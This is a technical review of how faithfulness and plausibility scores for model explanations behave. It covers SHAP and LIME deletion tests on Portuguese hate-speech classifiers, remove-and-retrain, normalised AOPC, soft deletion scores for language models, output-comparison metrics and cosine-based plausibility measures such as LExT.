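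Random deletion did a lot of damage too, because the comments are short. The example with "corrupta" has eight words, so deleting seven at random removes "corrupta" seven times out of eight.

### SHAP may have deleted most of the comment

SHAP's 39-point result on the random forest looks like the strongest in the study. It comes from the Top-W rule with W set to 0.5, which sets no fixed limit on the number of words.

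Carvalho and colleagues report how many function words and content words each method selected. Together, these come to 4.19 words per comment for random words, for LIME and for SHAP on XGBoost, which is close to 4, the average of the four values of K. For SHAP on the random forest, the total is 11.85. They do not state which settings these averages cover, but a rule that stops at seven words could hardly average 11.85. If the figure describes the winning setting, SHAP deleted about 86% of an average comment, while the random baseline deleted seven words.

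This is plausible because SHAP values add up to the difference between the classifier's output and its average output. Half the comments are offensive, so the average probability is about 0.5 and the values for one comment can add up to at most about 0.5. A budget of 0.5 therefore imposes almost no limit.

A method can get a high PerfDiff by deleting nearly every word. When a comment had no words left, the researchers counted it as not offensive, so that every method would be scored on the same comments. If an explanation always named every word, all the comments would be empty and count as not offensive, which is right for half of them. F1 would be 0.67 for the harmless class and 0 for the offensive one, or 0.33 on average. Using that average, PerfDiff would be 46 points, higher than for any method in the table, although the explanation contains no information about the classifier.

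Salles and colleagues had already found that SHAP returned longer lists than LIME on the same data. Across four neural classifiers, SHAP selected between 7.3 and 10.0 words per comment, and LIME between 5.3 and 5.6. SHAP also had higher comprehensiveness on all four, for example 0.932 against 0.881 on one of them. Neither study separates the quality of the words SHAP selected from their number.

The usual control is to delete as many random words from each comment as the explanation names. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses the same kind of control to test explanations of video. The Top-K results come closest to it here, since every method deletes the same number of words at each K. Carvalho and colleagues plotted those results and found that deleting the words chosen by SHAP or LIME hurt both classifiers more than deleting random words. SHAP therefore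 probably carries information about the random forest, but 39 points overstates how much.

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also favoured SHAP and LIME, because they had more settings to choose from. Each had eleven on the random forest and twelve on XGBoost, and the study reports the one that hurt the classifier's performance most. Random words had four settings, and each language model had two prompts.

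### The language models had no baseline of their own

Carvalho and colleagues doubt that language models are useful as explainers because the models' RandomDiff was higher than that of random words. But they deleted random words only when testing the random forest and XGBoost, not when testing Llama and Gemma.

The classifiers started from different levels. Gemma lost 22 points, more than the random forest lost when random words were deleted, but it ended further from 0.50 because it had started at 0.87. Llama's RandomDiff of 11 equals the figure for random words on XGBoost and is one point above the figure for the random forest. The language models also named only 2.5 to 4.2 words per comment, while the random baseline deleted seven.

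A language model may also be less affected by missing words, since it can use the rest of the sentence. If random deletion had lowered Gemma's score by 5 points, its own keywords would look very good, but a drop of 20 would make them look almost worthless.

A fair test would use the same classifier for both explanations. LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so researchers could apply it to Gemma, delete as many of the words LIME identifies as Gemma named in its own explanation, and compare how each set of deletions affects Gemma's predictions. The published comparison is between SHAP's explanations of a random forest and Gemma's explanations of its own predictions, so the difference could come from either the explanation or the classifier.

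The comparison with human highlights is also uneven because only the offensive comments have highlights. Deleting the highlighted words presumably left the harmless half unchanged, while deleting the keywords chosen by SHAP or LIME could change every comment. A 25-point fall is large when only half the comments were changed.

### Why RandomDiff misleads

Carvalho and colleagues write that SHAP and LIME had the highest PerfDiff and the lowest RandomDiff, but SHAP's RandomDiff was not the lowest. On the random forest it was 10 points, the same as for random words, because removing SHAP's keywords lowered F1 to 0.40 and removing random words left it at 0.60, each ten points from the 0.50 expected from guessing. On XGBoost, SHAP's RandomDiff was 8 points, compared with 2 for human highlights.

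The problem here is the score itself. The study's example comment, "They are repulsive human beings", becomes "not offensive" once "repulsive" is removed. If removing an explanation's keywords reversed the classifier's answer like this on every comment it had labelled correctly, F1 would fall far below 0.50. One of the most effective explanations possible would then get one of the worst RandomDiff scores.

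Both scores also depend on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg say tests of faithfulness should not use. If an explanation correctly identifies the word that caused the random forest's mistake, deleting that word may correct the mistake and raise F1, lowering the faithful explanation's score. Counting how often deletions change the classifier's answer would avoid this.

### Damage without resemblance

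The study also compared each set of keywords with the two annotators' combined highlights for the offensive comments.

| Source of keywords | Jaccard index on the random forest | Jaccard index on XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random unmarked words | 0.09 | 0.09 |

On XGBoost, LIME's keywords overlapped most with the annotators' highlights, but removing SHAP's keywords lowered the classifier's performance more, by 37 points compared with 28 for LIME's. SHAP's overlap score of 0.12 was below chance and barely above that of the baseline that deliberately avoided the annotators' words. A developer who judged by overlap alone would have discarded the keywords whose removal hurt the classifier most.

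XGBoost may rely on words that people would not consider offensive, in which case SHAP's list is faithful but implausible. The evidence is only suggestive, because SHAP's 37 points come from a Min-W setting that may have deleted more words than LIME did, and the study does not report which settings the overlap figures cover. Gemma's keywords scored 0.28 to 0.30, closer to the highlights than any others except LIME's on XGBoost.

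### Text unlike the training data

Even with the number of words matched, a classifier could still react to how unnatural a text is with words missing. Testers usually worry that they cannot tell this reaction from the effect of the missing information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this misidentifies the problem. They argue that when a tester replaces some words and a single trained model's output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. They think people should worry instead that the model's response to strange text depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training started, because the training data contained no such text.

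Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask, a placeholder for a missing word. The model never saw a mask on its own in training. Suppose one training run leaves it 90% sure that a mask is positive. Replacing "excellent" then changes almost nothing, so the word looks unimportant. If another run leaves the model 10% sure, the same word looks decisive. Readers expect a faithfulness score to reflect what the model learned, but here it depends on how the training run happened to leave the model classifying a mask.

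Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by applying each to random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the word with a mask or made the network ignore the word's position. Cutting the word out, as the Portuguese study did, lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than the best alternative. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more. For images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the replacements that remove the most information also move the picture away from the training data fastest.

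Their main remedy is to show the model incomplete text during training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once complete and once with only 5% to 50% of its words, with the same label both times. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

Retraining also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. The score for random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the highest-scoring one, fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Random search scored higher than LIME on the ordinary models and lower on the retrained ones, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. High scores were easier to get on the ordinary models because an odd-looking text could send their confidence to 0 or 1.

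Only people who can train the model can use this remedy. They would also have to deploy the retrained version, because its score may not apply to the original.

In the Portuguese study, the problem probably affects some classifiers more than others. The random forest and XGBoost ignore word order, and any comment already lacks most of the words in their vocabulary, so removing two words just gives them a shorter comment. Removing twelve of fourteen words still gives them an unusual one. For Llama and Gemma, removing even one word can leave a broken sentence.

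Zaman and Belinkov (2022) avoid deletion in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They gave multilingual classifiers the same sentences in English and four other languages, matched up the words, and checked whether an attribution method ranked matching words similarly. Gradient times input reached an average rank correlation of 0.72 when they took the length of each word's vector of attributions, but only 0.06 when they averaged the numbers in it. LIME reached 0.04. The texts are all natural, but the test measures consistency, so a method that ignored the classifier and ranked words by word length would probably do reasonably well.

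### Retraining after removal

Another way to address the unnatural-text problem is to delete the supposedly important inputs from the training data as well, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The new model has learned from incomplete examples, so incomplete test examples resemble its training data. If its accuracy is low, the deleted parts must have contained information that the rest could not replace.

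Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test for images as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Their classifier was right on 76.68% of intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the first classifier had not been trained on damaged photographs, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information to classify most of them correctly.

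Retraining also changed the results for attribution methods. Three common methods, including integrated gradients, seemed to find important pixels when the model wasn't retrained, because deleting those pixels quickly lowered accuracy. With retraining, deleting them lowered accuracy no more than deleting random pixels did, and often less.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one whose explanations they are testing, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable, but inputs can be informative without a particular model using them. A court that wants to know why the original model made a particular decision therefore learns little from the retrained model's accuracy.

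A second weakness is redundancy. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model might rely entirely on "great". If that word is masked, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" and lose no accuracy, which makes a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recalculate the explanation after each round. They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, find the words most important to the new model, mask those as well, and repeat. A faithful method should soon find "liked". At every step they compare the accuracy with that of a model trained with the same share of words masked at random.

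The comparison gives a percentage, which is 0% if masking what the explanation highlights lowers accuracy no more than random masking does, and would be 100% if accuracy fell to its minimum immediately. No attribution method was consistently best across eight datasets and two kinds of network. On SNLI's sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa and −13.9% with an older type of network. With RoBERTa, it was the best of three methods on film reviews and the worst on three sets of artificial question-answering tasks. A method's success on Portuguese hate speech with decision trees is therefore a poor guide to its success elsewhere.

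Masking can also leak the answer. If the keywords for negative reviews often include "bad", masking them removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues suspect this is why accuracy rose slightly in one experiment as they masked more words. They argue that the leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

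Retraining may not reward faithfulness at all. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the ROAR test. Blurring adds no information about the model to a map, yet it improved the score in 150 of 162 comparisons. This is probably because the test deletes solid patches when the map is blurred, removing whole parts of an object. In bird photographs, deleting half the picture as one random rectangle left a retrained classifier with 28% accuracy, while deleting half the pixels at random left it with 71%. Human highlights are often continuous phrases, so scattered random words may be too weak a control for them as well.

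Retraining the random forest and XGBoost would have taken little compute because they learned from only 5,600 comments, but retraining large language models is usually impractical. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) offers a compromise close to the remedy of Hase and colleagues. It trains the model once on examples that include masked words, then runs the repeated masking test on that same model, so the score describes the model that people will use. At each step, it checks that the masked text still resembles the model's training data.

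### What each model allows

Even when the text looks natural, a score can depend more on the model than on the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two simple models whose correct explanations are known. Each model adds up the weights of whichever of four words are present, so the weights are the true attributions. Both models output 1.0 when all four words are present.

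Edin and colleagues delete the words one at a time and average the cumulative falls. For Model 1, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, deleting the words in the correct order produces falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For Model 2, with weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because Model 2 depends mostly on one word.

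Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

A perfect ranking now scores 1 for both models. The correction can also reverse a comparison. Suppose an attribution method makes the same mistake on both models, swapping the two most important words.

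| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit (correct order) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Lower limit (reverse order) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| AOPC with the top two words swapped | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| Normalised AOPC with the top two words swapped | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The unnormalised score favours Model 2's explanation, while the normalised score favours Model 1's. In Model 1 the swapped words have similar weights (0.4 and 0.3), so the mistake is minor. In Model 2 the weights are 0.7 and 0.2.

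Real models differ just as much. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit for AOPC was around 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues then ranked several models, and eight attribution methods within each model, before and after normalising. The table shows how well the two sets of rankings agree, measured by Kendall's rank correlation.

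| Dataset | Models, by comprehensiveness | Models, by sufficiency | Methods, by comprehensiveness | Methods, by sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News articles | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising the scores often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but had much less effect on the order of attribution methods within a model. Someone choosing between SHAP and LIME for one classifier can therefore usually skip normalisation, but it is needed for comparing classifiers. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalised scores across models.

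Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, and a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which extends only the few most promising orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most datasets and took about a minute for a 100-word text. AG News needed 1,000, perhaps because its models' predictions change only when several words are deleted together.

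Large differences between models can remain after normalising. For the best attribution method on the longer Yelp reviews, normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 with one network and 0.44 with another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second network combines words in ways that attribution methods do not capture.

The correction matters for Salles and colleagues' conclusion that the best Portuguese hate speech classifiers fail to give faithful explanations. Their most accurate model, BERTimbau, had an F1 of 0.92 and a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with SHAP, while the least accurate had an F1 of 0.87 and a comprehensiveness of 0.93. But BERTimbau's keywords were almost sufficient on their own, since its probability fell by only 0.02 when it was given only those keywords. BERTimbau may use evidence from more of the words, in which case removing any short list would not lower its confidence much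 further. Salles and colleagues did not calculate the largest fall that removing a list of the same length could cause. Their criticism holds if that limit is close to 1, but if it is close to 0.65, BERTimbau's explanations are about as good as lists of that length can be.

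## Deletion scores when the output is free text

When a classifier's probability for "offensive" falls from 0.90 to 0.25 after a deletion, subtraction gives the size of the effect, but free-text outputs can't be subtracted. If a tester deletes a word from an article, a language model may write a different summary, or the same summary in other words, and the tester has to decide how big that change is. A deletion score for free text therefore depends on how the outputs are compared, and a poor comparison can make the score wrong even when the deletion is well designed.

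### Turning text into a number

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduce MExGen, a framework that applies versions of SHAP and LIME to summaries and answers. They tried several scalarizers, their term for functions that turn the output into a number.

One of them, Log Prob, needs no new text. The tester gives the model the altered input and calculates how probable the original output still is, averaged over its ℓ words:

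S(altered input) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log P(word t | altered input, earlier words of the original output), for t = 1, ..., ℓ

Suppose the original output has two words, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 given the full input. The average of their logarithms is −1.04. If a deletion lowers the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.05, the average becomes −1.96, so the effect of the deletion is 0.92.

Log Prob requires probabilities even for words that the model would hardly ever choose after the deletion, but many commercial models return only text. The other scalarizers compare the new text with the original.

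| Scalarizer | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts |
| BERTScore | How well the words of the two texts match, using embeddings that reflect each word's context |
| BARTScore | How probable the original text is as the output of a separate model that reads the new text |
| Log NLI | How strongly a separate model predicts that one text follows from the other |

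Wording and meaning can change by very different amounts. Suppose the original summary is "The match was cancelled". "Officials called off the game" means the same thing in different words, while "The match was not cancelled" adds one word and reverses the meaning. A comparison based mainly on shared words would score the reversal as the smaller change.

Free-text output requires a scalarizer at two steps, first to calculate the attributions and then to score them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried different pairings of scalarizers on news summaries by DistilBart, a small summarising model. When they scored with Log Prob or BARTScore, attributions calculated with the same scalarizer generally did best. An attribution method therefore has an advantage if the test compares outputs the same way the method did. Attributions from Log Prob did well under all three scoring scalarizers, so the researchers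 recommend Log Prob where probabilities are available.

C-LIME is a variant of LIME that removes only a few passages at a time. When the scalarizer that produced the attributions was also used to score them, C-LIME had the highest deletion score or tied for it in four of five combinations of model and dataset. In the version published in 2025, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than language models' self-explanations.

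The 2024 version includes a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, who saw highlighted articles and DistilBart's summaries of them. They compared attributions from Log Prob and BERTScore and chose which better explained how the model wrote the summary. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose BERTScore and 35.2% chose Log Prob. With L-SHAP, a variant of SHAP that considers only neighbouring passages, the shares were 60.2% and 34.1%. The automated evaluation had shown no such advantage for BERTScore.

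Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the survey agrees with the automated evaluation overall, but the results differ on this model and dataset. C-LIME and L-SHAP both had a deletion score of 14.7, while PartitionSHAP, the standard text method in the SHAP software, had 10.7. Participants rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP, but their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly. The survey used only ten articles. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it measured plausibility, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues themselves describe it as a study of perception.

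### Keeping each word with a certain probability

Soft scores remove the need to choose how many keywords to delete. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, introduced two of them for classifiers, Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and Soft-NS for sufficiency. They objected that ordinary deletion treats all the deleted keywords as equally important and produces texts unlike the training data.

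Their remedy randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero, in proportion to the word's attribution. They then checked how often each score was higher for a real attribution than for random numbers. Soft-NC was higher 52.9% of the time, against 39.4% for the ordinary version, and Soft-NS was higher 46.2% of the time, against 34.9%. Both are improvements, but chance would give 50%. Ties were not counted as successes, which may explain some of the shortfall, since the formulas produce ties whenever they set negative falls to zero.

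*ReAGent* (2024) used the soft scores for models that write text. As *Noiser* (2025) points out, the classifier formulas are hard to apply there because there is no predicted class whose probability can fall. The adapted version compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no word has a nonzero probability in both. With a vocabulary of two words, the distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.32.

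Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe the scores as follows. Attributions lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, each word stays with a probability equal to its attribution. For Soft-NC, each word disappears with that probability. If D is the resulting distance from the original next-word probabilities, and D₀ is the distance when every word is blank, then:

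Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

Higher is better for both scores. This version either keeps a whole word or removes it, whereas Zhao and Aletras blanked only part of each embedding. Each altered text therefore has gaps again, which soft deletion was partly meant to avoid.

### How a useless method can win

The attributions now determine both which words stay and how many. Suppose a model reads "They are repulsive human beings" and writes a note for a moderator that depends entirely on "repulsive". Keeping that word leaves the next-word probabilities unchanged, while deleting it changes them as much as a blank input would. Method A correctly gives "repulsive" 0.8 and every other word 0.1. Method B gives all five words 0.9, which doesn't show which word matters.

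| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of words kept for Soft-NS | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Average Soft-NS | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average Soft-NC | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Both scores with the expected share fixed at 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Method B wins on both scores because it keeps nearly everything in one test and removes nearly everything in the other.

The last row applies the correction that Huang and Chan propose. They choose a target share π and raise all of a method's attributions to a power α, picked so that their average equals π:

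(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the attribution of word i. Method A's attributions already average 0.24, so α is 1. For Method B, α is about 13.5, which turns each 0.9 into 0.24. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected scores π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. Their correction adjusts for differences between attribution methods on the same model, not between models as normalised AOPC does.

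The power preserves the words' ranking by attribution but changes the gaps between their values. At π = 0.5, method A's 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.91 and 0.40. The corrected score therefore applies to the transformed attributions, not the original ones. Any positive power also leaves an attribution of zero unchanged, so a method that gives most words zero cannot reach a high target share.

### What the correction changed

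Huang and Chan first calculated the uncorrected scores for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on IMDb film reviews. The methods they compared included random attributions, Value Zeroing, which blanks the model's representation of a word and measures the effect, and their own new method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. The table shows the uncorrected and corrected Soft-NS side by side. The columns are on different scales, so only the ranks are comparable.

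| Attribution method | Expected words kept, uncorrected | Soft-NS (rank) | π-Soft-NS (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.574 (5) |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.568 (7) |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 (6) | 0.570 (6) |
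| Attention | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

With the correction, random numbers fell from second place to last, and the two lowest methods rose to the top. The two Soft-NS columns have a rank correlation of about −0.4, so a developer who relied on the uncorrected score would have done worse than one who ignored it. Other comparisons that use the uncorrected formulas, such as the one in *Noiser*, may have the same bias. It could also help explain why the plain gradient ranked first on both soft scores in the toolkit comparison by Dhaini and colleagues, since large attributions raise both scores at once.

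The correction works less well for Soft-NC. On the same reviews, random numbers scored 0.412 on π-Soft-NC, higher than five of the eight real methods. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random numbers scored 0.466 with Mistral 7B, another open model, the highest of all nine methods. Huang and Chan argue that random attributions do poorly under the corrected scores, but their results support this only for π-Soft-NS, where random numbers had the lowest average on every model. Even on π-Soft-NS, most methods clearly beat random numbers only when the test kept more than about half the words.

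Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on Llama over five datasets, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT. This lead depends largely on BoolQ, where values run from 1.56 to 2.40, while no value on the other four datasets exceeds 0.82. Soft-NC can go above 1 when deleting some of the words changes the output more than blanking all of them. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average falls to fourth place and Value Zeroing rises from eighth to first. Grad-ELLM also led on Mistral and on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but by less than 0.005 each time. It also had an advantage in these comparisons, because Huang and Chan set the number of network layers it used to whichever scored best on each dataset.

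The ranking also depends on whether the model recalculates its attention after the deletion. Normally it does, and it can then draw more heavily on the remaining words. When Huang and Chan held the attention at its original values, Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh on Llama's average π-Soft-NC. The normal version tests how the model would respond to a changed text, while the fixed version comes closer to measuring what each word contributed to the model's original output.

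### Shared words or shared meaning

The soft scores need the model's probabilities, so they can't be computed for models that return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to find which input sentences led to a chosen output sentence from such a model. In the main test, a model wrote a biography from about 15 short facts, such as "The debutyear is 1993". Each explanation method then tried to identify the facts that had led to one sentence of the biography.

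To score the choice, the researchers ran the model once with only the chosen facts and once without them, and measured how much of the target sentence remained in each output. The first result is sufficiency and the second is what they call "comprehensiveness", so low comprehensiveness is good, the reverse of ERASER's convention. A larger gap, calculated as sufficiency minus comprehensiveness, is meant to indicate a more faithful explanation.

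They measured survival in three ways:

- **Entailment:** a separate model judges whether the new biography implies the target sentence.
- **Cosine:** the score is the highest cosine similarity between the target and any sentence of the new biography.
- **Log-likelihood:** the score is the probability of the target sentence, rescaled so that the full input gets 1 and an empty one gets 0.

The table gives the gaps for biographies generated by Llama 3.1 8B. ESCI is the researchers' own method, a small network trained on a model's past outputs. String matching doesn't use the model. It picks facts that share names, numbers or similarly spelled words with the target sentence.

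| Facts chosen by | Entailment | Cosine | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama itself, when asked | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching scores ten times as high as ESCI under cosine but only about half as high under entailment. Rezaee and colleagues attribute its high cosine score to direct word overlap. String matching chooses facts that contain the target's words, the model repeats those words in the new biography, and the cosine is high whether or not the sentence still makes the same claim. Llama's own choices get a positive score under entailment, which makes them look somewhat faithful, but a negative score under cosine, which makes them look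 worse than useless.

LIME's lead under cosine needs a different explanation, because LIME also comes first under entailment. Rezaee and colleagues fitted LIME to BERTScore instead of sentence cosine so that it would not be tuned to the score used to judge it. However, BERTScore is built from cosine similarities between word embeddings, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that attributions from BERTScore and from Sim were very similar. LIME therefore probably still had some of the advantage of being fitted to the score used to judge it.

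Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard. It detects differences that cosine similarity can miss, such as a changed date, but it can also reject a correct explanation. In one of their examples, the input gives a baseball player's birth date as 28 March 1969, but Llama wrote 1968. Suppose an explanation correctly names the birth date fact, and the model, given only that fact, writes 1969. The new sentence contradicts the old one, so the explanation would fail on entailment, but it would score well on cosine similarity because the wording has barely changed.

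Their version of entailment is also weak because it drops "neither", one of the judging model's three verdicts, and rescales the other two, "implies" and "contradicts". If a new biography doesn't mention the birth date, the judge might give "neither" 98% and each of the others 1%. After rescaling, the sentence about the birth date gets a survival score of 0.5 even though it is missing. This may partly explain why removing the chosen facts still left entailment scores of 0.42 to 0.54 for every method except random choice. The researchers attribute these scores to the models filling the gaps with what they had learned in training.

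A tester therefore has to decide first what counts as the same output. If the explanation is supposed to account for a factual claim, such as a dose or a date, entailment is the better starting point, with "neither" counted as a loss. If it is supposed to account for why the output mentions a subject at all, cosine may be enough. When a method ranks differently depending on the comparison, as string matching does, reporting only one comparison leaves out most of the result.

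Rezaee and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 2 9B, but those results are weak confirmation. For four of the eight methods, including ESCI and string matching, the entailment scores are exactly 0.180 higher than with Llama for sufficiency and exactly 0.060 higher for comprehensiveness. Separate runs of two models are very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the table may contain an error.

The methods could also select different numbers of facts, so a longer list could raise a method's score, as SHAP's may have done in the Portuguese study. An explanation naming every fact would have a log-likelihood gap of 1, higher than string matching's 0.725.

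## Cosine similarity as a measure of plausibility

Rezaee and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how much a model's output changed. Other researchers use it to judge how plausible an explanation is, either by comparing the explanation with one that an expert wrote or by comparing its keywords with one another.

### Comparing an explanation with an expert's

In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) propose a score for how far to trust a language model's explanation of a medical answer. One part of the score, which they call accuracy, starts from the cosine similarity between embeddings of the model's explanation and an expert's. The embeddings come from BERT, an older language model. The explanations are full sentences, but the same calculation would work on two lists of keywords.

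Cosine similarity gives credit to texts that explain nothing. In one example, the expert's explanation was that doctors often recommend morphine for acute pain in patients with STEMI, a type of heart attack.

| Text offered as the explanation | Cosine with the expert's explanation |
|---|---|
| (blank) | 0.31 |
| "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?" | 0.46 |
| "I have compiled the results of my search as follows:" | 0.60 |

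Shailya and colleagues call the last kind of text incomplete, and elsewhere give its score as 0.58. In a worse case, the expert explained why opioid pain relief was reasonable for a man with broken ribs, and the model wrote gibberish that mentioned a lesson on Kubernetes, a tool for running software in data centres. The cosine similarity between the two texts was still 0.88.

### Weighting by medical terms

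To repair this, Shailya and colleagues multiply the cosine by a weight. A separate model, which recognises 41 kinds of medical term, lists the terms in both explanations. The weight depends on how many of them match:

weight = (terms that both explanations use / terms in the model's explanation)^0.2

accuracy = cosine × weight

The gibberish about Kubernetes contains no medical terms, so its weight is 0 and its accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0. (Strictly, the fraction is 0/0, which they evidently treat as 0.)

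The weight filters out text with no medical content but little else. Raising a fraction to the power 0.2 moves it towards 1, so an explanation with ten medical terms, only one of which the expert used, still gets a weight of 0.63. Omissions don't lower the weight, because the formula divides by the number of terms in the model's explanation. The expert's explanation for the man with broken ribs contained seven terms, but a model that mentioned only "pain" would get the full weight of 1. A model that contradicted the expert by writing that opioids are not reasonable for this pain would also get a weight of 1.

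Irrelevant text can also contain medical words. One model was asked whether a patient should get hydromorphone, an opioid. Its reply, that it was a digital assistant for healthcare professionals, scored 0.75. For cases where the weight fails, Shailya and colleagues have a larger model write a question that the explanation would answer, then take the cosine between that question and the original one. In this example that cosine was lower, at 0.39, but it also relies on embeddings and so has the same weaknesses.

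LExT's plausibility score averages this measure of correctness with consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of the cosine over repeated runs or reworded prompts. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so consistency is always at least 0.75. In one example, a model's explanation had a cosine of 0.87 on the first run and had turned into nonsense, with a cosine of 0.32, by the fifth. If the other runs had all scored 0.87, consistency would still have been about 0.95. Across six models and two datasets, consistency never fell below 0.96, which adds almost 0.5 to every model's plausibility. Meditron, a medical model that often wrote dialogue instead of answering, scored only 0.33 for correctness on questions about pain relief but 0.66 for plausibility.

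The final LExT score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and a faithfulness score, which includes a deletion test on keywords. The researchers have the model list the five words it needed for its answer, then black them out and ask again. A reply that there is no longer enough information earns credit. Meditron came second of the six models on this test for the pain questions, with 0.59, but Shailya and colleagues attribute this to how often it answers "Unknown" anyway. They report no comparison of LExT with human ratings, so it is unclear how well even the weighted cosine matches what doctors would find convincing.

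### Why unrelated texts score high

Many models give all texts embeddings that point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Suppose the first coordinate is large for every text, and two unrelated texts have the embeddings (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The dot product is 100 and each vector has length √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate, the cosine would be 0.

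Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured anisotropy in nineteen embedding models. The most extreme case was GPT-2, an early language model. Random pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and one of the model's 768 coordinates accounted for 41% of the variance.

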